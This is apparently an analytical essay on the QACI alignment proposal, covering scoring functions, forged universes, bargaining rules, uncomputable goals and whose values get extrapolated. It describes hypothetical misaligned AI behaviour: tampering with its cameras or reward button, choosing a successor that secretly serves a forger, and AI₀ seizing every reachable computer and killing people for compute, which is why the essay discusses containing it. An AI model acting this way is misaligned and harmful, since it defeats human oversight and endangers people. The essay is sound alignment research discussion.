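A character in Leake's dialogue proposes telling the AI to choose the output after which it expects to observe a nice world. When the inventor asks what would happen if the AI succeeded, the character realizes that it would tamper with its inputs. An AI that watches the world through cameras could cure diseases, but it would be much easier to play itself recordings of healthy people.

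*Embedded Agency* illustrates the same failure with a reward button that the programmers press when they approve of the AI's actions. A capable AI would take control of the button. Building the button into the AI, inside a box that punishes tampering, only delays this, because an AI that pursues the box's output still gains by controlling the box. The survey credits Daniel Dewey with a change that removes the incentive. The AI predicts the result of each plan and uses the box as it is now to rate that prediction, so a plan to hack the box gets a bad rating.

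QACI does something similar. In Leake's dialogue, which follows PreDCA on this point, the goal describes the universe from the outside, starting at its first moment, and the AI asks which action would be best for the AI somewhere inside that universe to take. Fake camera footage changes what the AI sees but not the universe in the formula. In the later version, the formula only has to find Cindy's desk in that universe and work out what number her answer would give to each action.

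This puts the AI back in Alexei's position, where it has a fixed function from actions to numbers and only has to find an action with a high number.

### What Cindy's function can use

Besides the three files, Cindy's function receives the universe α, the question location γ_q and the shared string ξ, so her answer can depend on facts she doesn't know. With α, the function can run the universe forward to compute what an action would lead to, or give different scores in different universes. If the description of α is short enough, she can copy it into the next file, and the Cindy who opens that file can read the laws of her universe.

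EvalMath, the function that turns her text into mathematics, can't accept everything she might write. If her language let her refer freely to the value of her own answer, she could define that answer as a function that gives an action 1 when the answer itself gives it less than 0.5, and 0 otherwise, but no such function exists. More generally, Alfred Tarski's theorem shows that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. EvalMath therefore needs a stronger language than the one it evaluates, but every nested call contains EvalMath.

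Leake and Persson leave the choice of language open. One option is to give each week its own language, so that week 1's language can define evaluation for week 2, week 2's can define it for week 3, and so on. A deliberation that must end by week 1,000 then needs only 1,000 languages.

### Adding up the universes

So far the universe and the location of the question have been fixed. The AI's goal, which Leake and Persson call Score, combines the results for all of them. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

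Score(a) = Σ W · N(u) · u(a)

Here *a* is an action and u(a) is the number that a scoring function u gives it. W is the weight of one way of locating the question. It is the product of five numbers: the weight of the universe, the simplicity weight of ξ, and the three weights with which Loc finds the two observations and the question. Combinations count only if the second observation comes after the question. N(u) is the share of u among all the scoring functions that come from that location.

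Suppose the universe has a weight of 10^(−20), ξ has 10^(−10), and each of the three searches gives 10^(−8). Then W is 10^(−54). Another combination with a W of 10^(−57) has a thousandth of the influence. The scores are tiny, but the AI only has to compare them.

N(u) comes from the scaling that gives every question location a total of 1. This scaling lets a backup with no real answer keep its influence, but it can also protect Cindy from a forgery. Suppose the first combination is Cindy's desk, where the answers have a total weight of 10^(−30), and the second is a forgery whose builder has made the answer very easy to find, with a total of 10^(−10). Without scaling, multiplying everything together would give 10^(−84) for the desk and 10^(−67) for the forgery, so the forgery would win by a factor of 10^17. After scaling, both answer totals are 1 and the desk is ahead by a factor of 1,000.

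The scaling is meant to avoid penalizing long deliberations, but in the published formula only the first answer has to be found in the outermost search. The later calls happen inside the expression, so a long chain would not be penalized even without scaling. The scaling does protect a slow or awkwardly stored first answer. Without it, and with weights that fall as the square of time, an answer that Cindy saved on the sixth day would count 1/36 as much as one she saved on the first.

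### When a minority decides

Averaging would often drown out the forgeries, as Leake hopes. In this table, Cindy's functions have 90% of the total weight and a forger's have 10%. (The weights have been rescaled to add up to 1.)

| Action | Cindy's score | Forger's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: launch a successor that Cindy trusts | 0.90 | 0 | 0.810 |
| B: do nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0.450 |
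| C: launch a successor that openly serves the forger | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| D: launch a successor that secretly serves the forger | 0.85 | 1 | 0.865 |

With only the first three actions available, A wins easily, but D wins once it is added. Cindy missed D's flaw in her deliberation and rates D only 0.05 below A, so the forger's 10% of the weight is enough to reverse her preference. With that share, a forger can overturn any preference of Cindy's smaller than about 0.11. With 0.1% of the weight, the limit is about 0.001, which is still a problem if Cindy's functions score many actions almost equally. If actions can be a megabyte long, there are at least 2^8,000,000 possible actions.

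Cindy could defend herself by giving 1 to A and 0 to everything else, which would leave D with only 0.1 against A's 0.9. But her imagined week can go many ways, so different versions of her may pick different favourites. If 1,000 equally likely versions each gave 1 to a different action, each favourite would average 0.0009 and the forger's D would win with 0.1. She does better with a test that many actions can pass, provided that nearly every version of her would arrive at the same test.

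The formula in *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* also forces each score into a fixed range before weighting it. Otherwise a location with a weight of 10^(−12) could return a score of 10^20 and outweigh everything else. The same post suggests cancelling noise by asking about each pair of actions in both orders. A garbled function that always picks whichever action comes first will rank A above B and then B above A, so it adds nothing to either.

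The improvements Leake lists for further work include giving less weight to extreme scores and giving each scoring function a fixed budget of points to distribute. Neither looks clearly better than the plain average. Giving less weight to extreme scores would also weaken Cindy's all-or-nothing defence. A fixed budget favours whoever knows exactly which action to back. If Cindy accepts a million possible successors and divides her points equally among them, each gets 0.0000009 after weighting, while the forger's single choice gets 0.1.

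### What Rose bargaining would add

Leake and Persson tentatively suggest replacing the average with Rose ("random-order surplus extraction"), a bargaining rule by a researcher who uses the forum name Diffractor. Rose is meant to make it harder for the agents behind some scoring functions to gain by threatening the others.

Bob can choose between two projects. One earns him $40 and Alice nothing, while the other earns him $30 and Alice $40. Alice can't act, but she can pay him. The second project earns more for the pair, so they need to agree on how to divide its $70. One way is to work out what each would get if the talks failed, then split the gain over that equally. If Bob would choose the first project, the gain is $30, so he ends up with $55 and Alice with $15.

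Now Bob acquires a machine that can destroy $100 of Alice's money while earning him nothing. If he threatens to use it if the talks fail, the starting point becomes zero for him and minus $100 for her. The gain from agreeing is now $170, so he ends up with $85 and she loses $15. Bob is $30 richer without having switched the machine on, which gives him an incentive to build a more destructive one.

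Under Rose, Alice pays Bob just enough to match the $40 he could earn by looking after his own interests. She keeps $30, and the machine makes no difference. When both sides can act, the rule averages over who makes the first demand.

In QACI, this should give a forger less reason to invent an outcome that Cindy would dread and score it highly to extract a concession. Under Rose, a party gains nothing from merely being able to destroy value, but it can still gain by threatening to harm the other side only if that side refuses to cooperate. The size of that gain depends on what the threatener wanted rather than on how much harm it could do.

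Fitting the rule to Score would also take more work. Rose treats identical parties equally, whereas Score has to combine an enormous number of functions with very unequal weights. Unless the weights were included somehow, a forger's function might count as much as Cindy's. A bargain also usually gives every party something. In the first three rows of the table, averaging selects A and the forger gets nothing, while a bargaining rule might select a compromise, such as a successor that reserves a few galaxies for the forger. Rose would help against threats, but it might also concede something to forgers who hadn't made any threats.

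### Scoring actions instead of worlds

Leake chose to rate actions instead of outcomes because the AI has to guess at an intractable piece of mathematics either way. The formula already describes the universe in order to locate Cindy, who can then supply the scores directly.

Leake and Persson considered asking Cindy for a utility function over worlds. They concluded that this would restrict how the AI may choose its action without making the goal easier to estimate. Cindy can still use a utility function in her answer. For example, she can give an expression that takes an action as input, places it in the universe α, runs the universe forward and rates the result.

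Leake and Persson did see one possible advantage in world utilities. An AI might notice that it can't affect much in the universes where a forger has captured the search, and so give them less attention. Suppose the best and worst actions in our world lead to outcomes worth 0.9 and 0.1, while every action in a forger's simulation leads to an outcome worth 0.5. The simulation would have no effect on the ranking of actions. With action scores, the forger can use the full range from 0 to 1 even if nothing in its world depends on the AI. However, a forger could build a world in which the AI's choice matters, and they say it isn't clear that the idea would help much.

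The change gives Cindy more responsibility. If the AI maximised a utility function over worlds, it would have to work out for itself what makes an action succeed. With action scores, it will pursue practical success only as far as her function rewards it.

### One action and then a successor

The AI chooses one action, such as outputting a Linux command that people then run. A continuous AI would instead observe the result, update its beliefs and act again. *one shot ai delegating embedded agency and decision theory* argues that the one-shot design loses nothing in principle, because the single action can contain the code for a continuous AI and an instruction to run it.

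Leake thinks it almost certain that the action would do this. A fixed command can't respond to surprises, so if Cindy's function scores commands by their long-run results, the best ones will start something that can. Leake calls the first AI AI₀ and its successor AI₁. AI₁ will be part of the world, as Emmy is, so AI₀ has to design it to protect its goal, understand its own hardware and improve itself without turning into something else.

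*Embedded Agency* calls the general problem robust delegation. The designer has all the power at first because it decides what the successor will be like, but the successor is much more intelligent. The designer can't check the successor by predicting its every action, because a designer who could do that wouldn't need the successor. We rely on similar trust on a small scale when we plan the route to a new city without planning every step. The survey reports mathematical results for this kind of trust only in limited cases, such as agents that aim for a result that is good enough. Cindy needs results that go beyond these cases before she can give AI₁ a reliable score.

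One of Leake's readers asked whether AI₀ has to maximise, or could settle for an action with a decent chance of saving the world. Settling would make it less likely to find an action like D, whose high score depends on an error. Quantilisation, a related method in the survey, starts with a distribution of actions that people trust on average and picks at random from the 1% with the highest scores. If the scores overestimate actions from the trusted distribution by an average of *c*, the expected overestimate for the chosen action is at most 100*c*.

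This suits QACI badly because it is hard to think of a distribution of Linux commands that people could trust and whose best 1% would include a working, safe superintelligence. According to the survey, such an agent also has no special reason to build successors that work the same way. AI₀ might choose with restraint but launch an unrestrained AI₁, unless Cindy's scores require AI₁ to be restrained too.

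Another reader would have preferred a weaker AI that starts working gradually, with its capabilities turned up only as far as necessary. This reader thinks AI₀ faces so many constraints that it probably has to be strongly superintelligent before it is useful. Orthogonal accepts something close to this. It wants a goal that is right from a certain level of capability onwards, and says people must make sure the system they launch is already past that level.

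### Can Cindy take over the hard philosophy?

The rough sketch says that QACI may be general enough to leave both the problem of embedded agency and the choice of a decision theory to the imagined person. A decision theory is a rule for choosing between actions, and the usual ones have trouble with embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about.

*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that cares only about money and can take either $5 or $10. Suppose it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $5. The expected value of an action is an average over outcomes given that action, so calculating it requires dividing by the action's probability. The probability of taking the $10 is zero, so its expected value is undefined. Some agents that reason by proof do even worse, because they can prove that taking the $10 would get them nothing and therefore take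 the $5. Since they never take the $10, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" counts as true in ordinary logic.

AI₀ avoids this problem because Score gives every action a number, including actions that AI₀ is certain not to take. But the numbers have to come from Cindy's function, and she can't calculate them well without deciding what would happen if the AI did something else. She has 19 years of imagined work to spend on this, which may be enough and is far more than anyone had spent on QACI when the sketch appeared.

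The post on one-shot AI expresses more confidence about delegating embedded agency than decision theory. It suggests that with QACI, the imagined people need only decide that the AI should choose the actions they prefer under their preferred decision theory.

Score fixes part of a decision theory before Cindy answers, because it weights each universe, multiplies that weight by a score and adds up the results. If Cindy concludes that a wise agent should ignore universes that somebody has built to manipulate it, she can design AI₁ to follow that principle, but she can't remove those universes from the sum that selects AI₁.

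### Everything the AI does besides its output

Score rates only the action that AI₀ returns, not how AI₀ finds it. Suppose AI₀ could find action A in a year on its own computer, or in a day by taking over every other computer it could reach. The action gets the same score either way, so Score gives AI₀ no reason to prefer using only its own computer. If the extra machines would also lead to a slightly better action, with a score of 0.82 instead of 0.81, AI₀ has a reason to take them over.

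Leake acknowledges that AI₀ would, if it could, take over the world and kill everyone in it to get more computing power. It might plausibly wreck its own hardware along the way, because nothing in its goal refers to that hardware as its own. The plan is therefore to contain it so thoroughly that the returned action is the only way it can predictably affect the world. The post on one-shot AI includes a similar caveat that even an AI that faithfully pursues the goal may have to be contained in every respect except its output.

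So Cindy can handle the problem of embedded agency for AI₁, but not for AI₀, which may do great damage before anyone reads her answer. Giving AI₀ a goal with the same form as Alexei's game doesn't make it safe for AI₀ to behave like him. The people who launch AI₀ also can't count on it failing to notice where it is, because it has to understand physics, computers and people to find Cindy, and the observation files would probably include its own code.

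Containment also prevents AI₀ from asking people questions, because its only effect on the world is its final output. When a character in the dialogue doubts that an alien mind could guess what a person would think, the inventor replies that it can ask people. A contained AI₀ instead has to rely on its own reasoning and the files it was given until AI₁ starts.

The one-shot design makes containment somewhat easier, because the containment only has to last until AI₀ returns its action and halts. Once AI₀ has halted, it has no use for more computing power, so it has no reason to choose an output that would get it more. But AI₀ has to be capable of designing a superintelligence, and the containment has to hold against it until it has done so. Leake lists two alternatives as future work, which are better containment and a goal that covers the AI's side effects as well as its output.

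## Can a real AI pursue a goal that nobody can compute?

AI₀ has to return an action with a high score, but it can't calculate any action's score. Score adds up results from every universe that a computer could run, and the part that matters most to us depends on what Cindy would conclude after 19 years of imagined work. People often object to QACI for this reason.

### Why nobody can calculate Score

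The amount of computation alone would be prohibitive. Suppose the program that finds Cindy's file is 1,000 bits long, and an AI looks for it by testing all 2^1,000 programs of that length, or about 10^301. If the AI could run one test at every Planck-sized place and moment in the observable universe's history, it would complete about 10^246 tests, too few by a factor of 10^55. Each test would also require simulating our universe up to the day Cindy sits down, and then building an altered version for each of the 2^8,000,000,000 files that could replace hers.

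Faster computers wouldn't help with some of the other steps, because no algorithm can carry them out. The locating programs have to halt on every input, and Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* takes the set of all such programs as given. A definition can refer to that set, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will halt. Cindy's answer may add more problems of this kind, because she can use any expression with a definite value. For example, she could write a function that scores an action as 1 if a certain program runs forever and 0 if it stops.

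Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but the version of the simplicity prior that Leake and Persson suggest gives less weight to slow programs as well as long ones. A computer could therefore approximate the true weight as closely as needed by running enough programs for long enough, though there would be far too many to run in practice.

*The formal goal is a pointer* (Morphism, 2024) lists the usual forms of the objection. Some people ask how an AI is supposed to do all the simulating, and others point out that the definition isn't computable. Still others say that if we could calculate it with any precision, we could probably upload some humans (run detailed copies of their brains) instead.

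### Guessing the value of a formula

The reply in Leake's dialogue is that an AI would have to make reasonable guesses to maximise expected utility, whatever its goal. As an example, the inventor considers all the worlds that start in some simple state and eventually lead to the room where they are talking, with the same people in it, and asks whether a certain colleague is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. Taken literally, the question requires computing the whole history of the universe, but anyone who knows the colleague can answer it in a second.

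People can do this in pure mathematics too. Nobody will ever count the primes below 10^100 one by one, but the prime number theorem lets us estimate that there are about 4.36 × 10^97 of them.

Leake leaves this kind of guessing entirely to the AI. The formula gives each action one true score, and the AI has beliefs about that score, just as it has beliefs about tomorrow's weather. This is called logical uncertainty, which means not knowing the answer to a question that logic alone settles. The AI then chooses the action with the highest expected score,

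E[Score(a)] = Σ s · P(Score(a) = s)

where P is the AI's own probability that the score is s.

Morphism goes further and argues that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of what a formal goal is for. A self-improving AI will eventually have a better model of our values than we do, whether or not it cares about them, so the goal only has to point to those values. The process in the definition can be as intractable as we like, provided it would lead to them, because the AI will know where the process leads and find a quicker way there. The AI will soon realise that its goal mostly reduces to human values if QACI works. If not, it will realise that too, and maximise whatever the formula picks out instead. The post, which first appeared as *all we need is a pointer*, includes a footnote predicting that AI₁ would need little or no simulation.

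How much an AI can work out without simulating Cindy depends on the question. If she spent her 1,000 weeks looking for the factors of a large number, the AI could factor the number itself and know what she would report, without predicting her notes. But if her conclusion depended on which book she happened to open in week 12, the AI would have to predict details like that. Morphism's footnote is plausible if questions about values are like the factoring problem. That would also undermine the point about uploading, because the AI could predict the conclusion without a copy of anyone's brain.

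Another commenter on Morphism's post connects the argument with the description theory of meaning, the view that we refer to things through descriptions. Someone who has never heard of atomic numbers can still refer to gold as the yellow metal that chemists call "gold", and someone looking at a closed box can refer to its contents. This is a good defence of pointers, but anyone deciding whether to pay $1,000 for the box needs a decent guess about what is in it.

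### How good do the guesses have to be?

The examples show that a goal can guide an agent even if no machine can evaluate it, so uncomputability alone doesn't rule out QACI. But they don't show that an AI's guesses about QACI's goal would be good enough. Theorems limit how far off the estimate about the primes can be, and a wrong guess about the colleague does no harm. No known theorem limits the error in guesses about Cindy, and a wrong guess about her could be a permanent disaster.

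An AI that chooses the action with the highest estimated score also tends to choose one whose score it has overestimated. Suppose a million useless actions have a true score of 0.5 and one good action has a true score of 0.7. The AI's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, so each estimate on its own is fairly accurate. But the highest estimate among the useless actions will be about 0.74, and the AI will probably choose that action over the good one. This effect is called the optimiser's curse.

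An AI that knows how large its errors usually are can correct for this by trusting surprisingly high estimates less. But it can't correct for an unknown error that affects all its estimates, such as misunderstanding what Cindy means by "harm".

Cindy may also be the easiest part of the formula to estimate, because the AI has plenty of data about people. It has none about forgers in other universes, whose functions also count towards Score. In the earlier table, the forger's action D won when the forger had 10% of the weight, but it would have lost with 1%. An AI that can't tell whether forgers have 1% or 10% of the weight doesn't know which action is best under its goal. When a character in the dialogue worries that the formula might describe strange alien worlds, the inventor treats this as a separate problem about where the formula points. But the AI has to estimate the weight of those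 worlds even if the formula points to the right place.

Two studies provide some evidence of how well current AI can predict a particular person's answers. Park, Zou, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave a language model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and asked it to answer as each of them. On a standard social survey, it matched their answers 85% as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. Peng, Gui, Merlau and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, compared people with their "digital twins", which are models supplied with detailed data about each person. People and twins did the same tasks in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2,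 where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Newer models may well do better.

Even perfect predictions of such surveys would fall far short of what QACI needs. Survey answers are short, and researchers can compare each prediction with what the person said. Cindy has to come up with ideas that nobody has had yet, build on them for 1,000 weeks, and express the result in mathematics, and nobody will ever see her real answer. In a comment collected in *All of Morphism's Comments + Replies*, Morphism says that a process like QACI turns doing philosophy into predicting how humans would do it with lots of time and resources. The argument for QACI concerns an AI that is smarter than people and should therefore guess at least as well as they do. It doesn't rely on language models being able to make such predictions.

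### Acting before the goal is clear

Even if an AI would eventually understand its goal, it might do something terrible first. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory and AI safety, raised this problem in the discussion of Morphism's post. Dai asked how to ensure that an AI avoids catastrophic mistakes while it is still too limited to understand its values fully, but is confident enough to do something useful. Dai's examples were Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Perhaps both had the right underlying values and would have avoided their disasters if they had been smarter or had thought for longer. Dai noted that Leake had recognised the problem, but Dai couldn't find a solution in the QACI posts.

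Suppose the AI is 70% sure that it has understood Cindy. If it has, action A scores 0.9, and if it hasn't, A is a disaster and scores 0. Doing nothing scores 0.5 either way. The expected score of A is then

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63

so the AI takes A and accepts a 30% chance of disaster.

It would do better to find out first. If it could settle the question before acting, it would take A when A was right and otherwise do nothing, for an expected score of

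0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

An AI that is unsure of its goal therefore has a good reason to study it before doing anything irreversible. AI₀ can follow this reasoning even though it acts only once, by returning a cautious AI₁ that continues the research. But this reason weakens as the AI's doubts shrink, and an AI that is wrongly certain about Cindy has no reason to study further. Waiting is also risky if somebody else might launch a dangerous AI in the meantime.

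Much therefore depends on whether the AI knows how unsure it should be. Morphism considers Dai's problem a very human one, because people in the ancestral environment who believed their own lies were better at deceiving others, so humans evolved to be clever but overconfident. An AI with no reason to deceive itself should be more rational than humans for its level of intelligence. Morphism puts the probability of this at 60% and wouldn't want to stake the fate of the universe on it.

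Dai asked how an AI trained alone would learn social skills, and why one trained with others wouldn't develop the same faults. Developers already use training to punish AIs for saying things people dislike, and Dai expects them to punish unwelcome thoughts too, once they can read an AI's thoughts. Morphism had conceded that this kind of punishment could teach an AI to deceive itself, but considered it a stupid mistake that people could avoid. Dai argued that safety plans have to allow for that mistake. I find Dai more persuasive, because QACI needs an AI that is well calibrated about an answer nobody can check, and ordinary training gives it no feedback on that.

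Morphism and Dai also disagreed about moral uncertainty. Morphism regarded it as just a part of maximising expected utility. Dai replied that some moral theories don't fit that framework, and that it is unclear how to weigh the theories that do. QACI partly avoids this dispute, because the AI averages guesses about a number between 0 and 1 and leaves the comparison of moral theories to Cindy.

### The Hippocratic principle

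Morphism suggests fixing this by adapting Kosoy's *Hippocratic principle*. Roughly, the AI shouldn't leave its user worse off than the user would have been without it, judged by the user's own values and beliefs. Morphism wants a version that doesn't refer directly to those values and beliefs, since avoiding such references is QACI's main advantage over PreDCA, but doesn't say what that version would look like.

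One possibility is to compare each action with an empty output. AI₀ could return action *a* only if

P(Score(a) ≥ Score(empty output)) ≥ 0.99

In the example above, A has only a 70% chance of being at least as good as doing nothing, so AI₀ would return nothing. But P still comes from the AI's own beliefs, so an AI that is wrongly 99.5% sure it has understood Cindy would pass the test and go ahead.

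Cindy could get much the same effect without changing the formula. If she gives success a score of 1, disaster 0 and the empty output 0.99, an AI that maximises the expected score will act only when it is more than 99% sure of success. This approach works only if the AI correctly predicts that she would score actions this way. These scores also leave a gap of 0.01 between success and doing nothing, so a forger with about 1% of the weight could block every useful action.

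### Could a weaker AI use QACI?

A safe design should ideally work at low capability first, so that people can find its faults while they can still correct them. The reader of Leake's dialogue who wanted the AI's capabilities turned up gradually imagined something like a friendly superhero with weak superintelligence and superhuman ethics. It could try to solve problems like embedded agency and stable self-improvement and then build a successor, as AI₀ is supposed to do. Or it could stay at its existing level of capability, use biotechnology, nanotechnology or computer security to end the period of greatest danger, and leave the remaining problems to people. The reader thought this second, more direct approach looked much easier and less risky.

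A commenter on Orthogonal's plans similarly asked for a method that becomes less useful, rather than catastrophic, when the AI is weaker. The commenter suggested trying QACI on easier problems, such as making an AI that accepts correction or one that produces as much diamond as possible.

Orthogonal replied that scoring actions instead of worlds should help. A weaker AI could return something modest, such as a textbook from the future or written advice on getting through the dangerous period. A stronger one might return instructions for building an AI that accepts correction. Orthogonal rejected the diamond test, arguing that data are easier to point to than diamonds. If the people in the intervals wanted diamonds, QACI would produce a diamond maximiser.

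Written advice has an advantage over a Linux command because people can read it before they act on it. But even modest advice takes more than a modest understanding of the goal, since the AI still has to estimate how Cindy's function would score each possible text. Because of the optimiser's curse, the AI is more likely to choose texts with flaws it has missed, and its readers might miss them too. The reply also fits poorly with Orthogonal's view that a goal has to be right only once an AI is above a certain level of capability. An AI that can do no better than give advice may well be below that level.

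A weaker AI might avoid the mathematics by reading the explanation of QACI in the observation files and trusting it. It would then be following an English description of the goal, which a formal goal is supposed to make unnecessary.

Researchers could start with a toy universe like the four-bit world, where a computer can work through every case if they also limit the programs it considers. They could give an AI the definition without the answer and compare its estimate with the exact value. This would show whether the AI's errors shrink as it becomes more capable, and whether it can tell how large they are. It wouldn't test whether the AI can predict a person.

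The need for a very capable AI also creates a timing problem. One critic expected everyone to be dead by the time an AI was powerful enough to implement QACI. Another commenter pointed out that an AI able to guess correctly about simulated universes could also guess correctly about nanotechnology, so the knowledge needed to build AI₀ would itself be dangerous. Leake keeps such work private because of this danger. In the dialogue, a character asks how to build the problem-solving AI. The inventor replies that people would die soon after anyone published a method, so the lack of a published method is little evidence that the problem is hard.

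## Would the person's answers deserve to be followed?

Suppose that the search finds Cindy's desk, the chain of imagined weeks works as intended, and AI₀ estimates the resulting scores correctly. The AI will then do what Cindy wants after 19 years of thought, which is good only if she wants good things.

Wei Dai also raised this problem in the discussion of *The formal goal is a pointer*. If Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried had bad values, and not just poor judgment, more time to think would only have made them more effective. Dai asked how QACI would make sure it starts from someone with the right values.

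### Would everyone arrive at the same values?

Morphism was 60% confident that Mao, Bankman-Fried and just about everyone else would converge on nearly the same values if they were rational enough and had a good enough decision theory. In that case, it hardly matters which person is chosen. If not, Morphism conceded, the problem is huge, and the only sure solution is to be the person whose values the AI extrapolates. Morphism took some comfort in the likely candidates being alignment researchers, who tend to have altruistic and cosmopolitan values. Dai replied that people could have said the same of Bankman-Fried, who was a prominent funder of altruistic causes before his company collapsed. Dai wasn't comfortable even with Dai's own extrapolated values, while Morphism would have been fairly comfortable with Bankman-Fried's.

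Morphism's claim is about people who are rational enough, and QACI doesn't make Cindy more rational. It gives her time, notes and computing power, but she starts every week with the same habits of thought. Dai's example was someone who goes to church every Sunday to maintain their faith and would use a superintelligent assistant for the same purpose. Such a person could spend 1,000 weeks reinforcing the faith they started with.

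The argument resumed in 2026 over Vladimir Putin, a much harder case than Cindy. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (CEV is short for coherent extrapolated volition), Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that most people we call evil would probably create a flourishing world if they had everything they wanted and could make themselves wiser. Habryka reasoned that dictators crush rivals and buy off cronies largely because they would otherwise lose power, and that they also have friends and people they love. Someone who hates Bob has a reason to hurt him, but only a very unusual mind would create trillions of copies of Bob to hurt. Habryka also didn't expect much suffering as a by-product of other aims. The most efficient way to produce meat, for example, is an industrial process that grows muscle and fat without a sentient cow.

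Several commenters disagreed, arguing that some people enjoy terrorising others and that a religious zealot might want a hell to exist even after losing the belief in God that first justified it. A selfish ruler might leave most of the universe unused and live in a small bubble with a few victims, so that cruelty made up a large share of everything that happened. Others doubted that Putin would reflect on his values at all.

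*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a reply to Habryka, guesses that between 5% and 50% of people value the suffering of others for its own sake and would still do so if they had godlike knowledge. One commenter put the share of people with more sadism than empathy at about 1%, rising to perhaps 10% among those who end up with absolute power. Another thought that fewer than 5% would want suffering on a large scale after reflection. These are all guesses that nobody in the discussion had a way to test.

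The reply also describes people who would ruin the future without being cruel, such as someone who believes that death gives life meaning and therefore makes everyone mortal forever. Such people matter more for QACI, because a team choosing a respondent would probably notice a sadist but might easily choose a kind person with one disastrous conviction.

Habryka's case for optimism only partly applies to Cindy. She is less likely to refuse to reflect, since that is what she has prepared to do. But Habryka imagines a ruler with an aligned AI that points out mistakes, and Cindy has no such adviser during her imagined weeks. Habryka's standard is also low, because he compares Putin's extrapolated values with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values. A team that can choose who answers should hold that person's values to a higher standard.

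### Learning things in a different order

Even one person might not have a single set of extrapolated values. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* imagines Hitler gaining perfect knowledge and the power to modify his own mind. If the knowledge comes first, he learns that Jews didn't cause what he blamed them for, and he gives up his anti-Semitism. If the power comes first, he makes his ideals permanent because he worries that his values might drift, and the knowledge then doesn't change them.

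A commenter objected that this Hitler would be making a mistake by his own standards, because he would have no reason to preserve a hatred based on a false belief. That may be right about this case, but the order could still matter where no false belief is involved. Many people dislike beer at first and come to enjoy it if they keep drinking it. Those who persist are glad they did, and those who give up don't miss it, so both outcomes are stable.

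Cindy can't rewire her brain, because every week starts with the original Cindy. Commenters on the same post considered a similar safeguard, in which a person's earlier self must approve any major change. But Cindy can still settle a question too early by writing her final scoring function in week 3, before learning something that would have changed her mind in week 300.

Yudkowsky's proposal has a term for this kind of unpredictability. It calls the range of places where someone's extrapolation might end up "spread", and the AI should act only where the possibilities agree. QACI takes an average instead. Suppose that small accidents lead 55% of the possible Cindys to one moral view and 45% to its opposite:

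| Action | Score from the 55% | Score from the 45% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the first view | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Act on the second view | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Leave the question open | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

AI₀ acts on the first view, although almost half of the possible Cindys consider it worthless. If they all foresaw the disagreement and gave 0.6 to leaving the question open, that option would win. So QACI can be as cautious as Yudkowsky's proposal, but only if Cindy thinks of leaving the question open.

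### What power does to people

Dai was uncomfortable with extrapolating anyone, Dai included, partly because Dai thought a person's values may depend on their situation. Someone living in a normal society may want different things once they hold the "keys to the universe", and perhaps shouldn't trust that later self. In Dai's example, the young, idealistic Mao shouldn't have trusted the Mao who came to power.

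QACI does fairly well on this example because it consults the earlier person. Cindy answers in an ordinary room before the AI exists, and she never gets used to ruling anything. But she knows what her answer is for, and 1,000 weeks of notes about the fate of the universe will keep reminding her.

She could also undo the protection herself. If she gives the highest score to a successor that obeys the living Cindy, AI₁ will take orders from the later self Dai distrusts, a woman with unlimited power. She might do this because she doesn't feel ready to settle everything in advance.

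Dai would rather point an AI at a social process that most people can justifiably trust than at any individual's reflection. He thinks that before designing such a process, people should make progress in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical questions get answered, and in the rules and institutions by which groups find things out. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* makes a related proposal, to keep the world from destroying itself and then hand the question of how to shape the universe back to a healthy process.

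Cindy could choose this herself by writing a function that favours a successor which protects such a process and otherwise leaves people alone. She would need the humility to give up the decision and enough judgment to recognise a good process, which is much less demanding than getting ethics right on her own. But nobody has designed such an institution yet, so she would have to design it during her weeks or leave that to the people alive after the launch.

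### Are Cindy's values locked in?

A character in Leake's dialogue objects that the AI should follow our values as they change, whereas QACI fixes them at one moment. The inventor replies that a reasonable person would use the interval to ask for a world in which people can reflect on their values, choose which ones they endorse, and keep doing philosophy to settle their conflicts, rather than to make everyone watch the most popular TV show of 2023.

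In that case QACI locks in only Cindy's standards for changing her mind. Another character argues that this is good, because most of us wouldn't want to be able to become someone who wants everybody to suffer as much as possible.

The reply works if Cindy's standards are good. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* asks us to imagine the Romans locking in their morals 2,000 years ago. A Roman respondent who asked only that people keep reflecting might have done little harm. But many Romans treated ancestral custom as an authority in itself, and a respondent who tested every new idea against it could have kept slavery forever while sincerely allowing debate. Cindy may have a similar blind spot, and she can correct it only if her standards let her recognise it.

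Her standards also have to cover moral uncertainty, since she will probably still be unsure which moral theory is right when she writes her final answer. Suppose she is 99% sure of a theory that gives action A a value of 10 and action B a value of 0. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that values A at 0 and B at a million, because it counts a million beings that the first theory ignores. The expected values are

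A: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

B: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

so a theory she hardly believes makes the decision. Morphism thought that forcing utilities to stay within bounds could solve the problem. If each theory has to use the range from 0 to 1, A gets 0.99 and B gets 0.01. But now the size of the stakes makes no difference. The result would be the same if the second theory counted a trillion extra beings, or only eleven.

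Some theories, such as a strict rule against lying, don't supply numbers. Morphism answered that these are almost certainly wrong, relying on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions acts as if maximising an expected utility, and Morphism was confident of meeting them. This argument treats one person's present preferences as strong evidence about ethics. Cindy would have years to re-examine it, but she might never do so if she started out as sure as Morphism.

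### Asking more people

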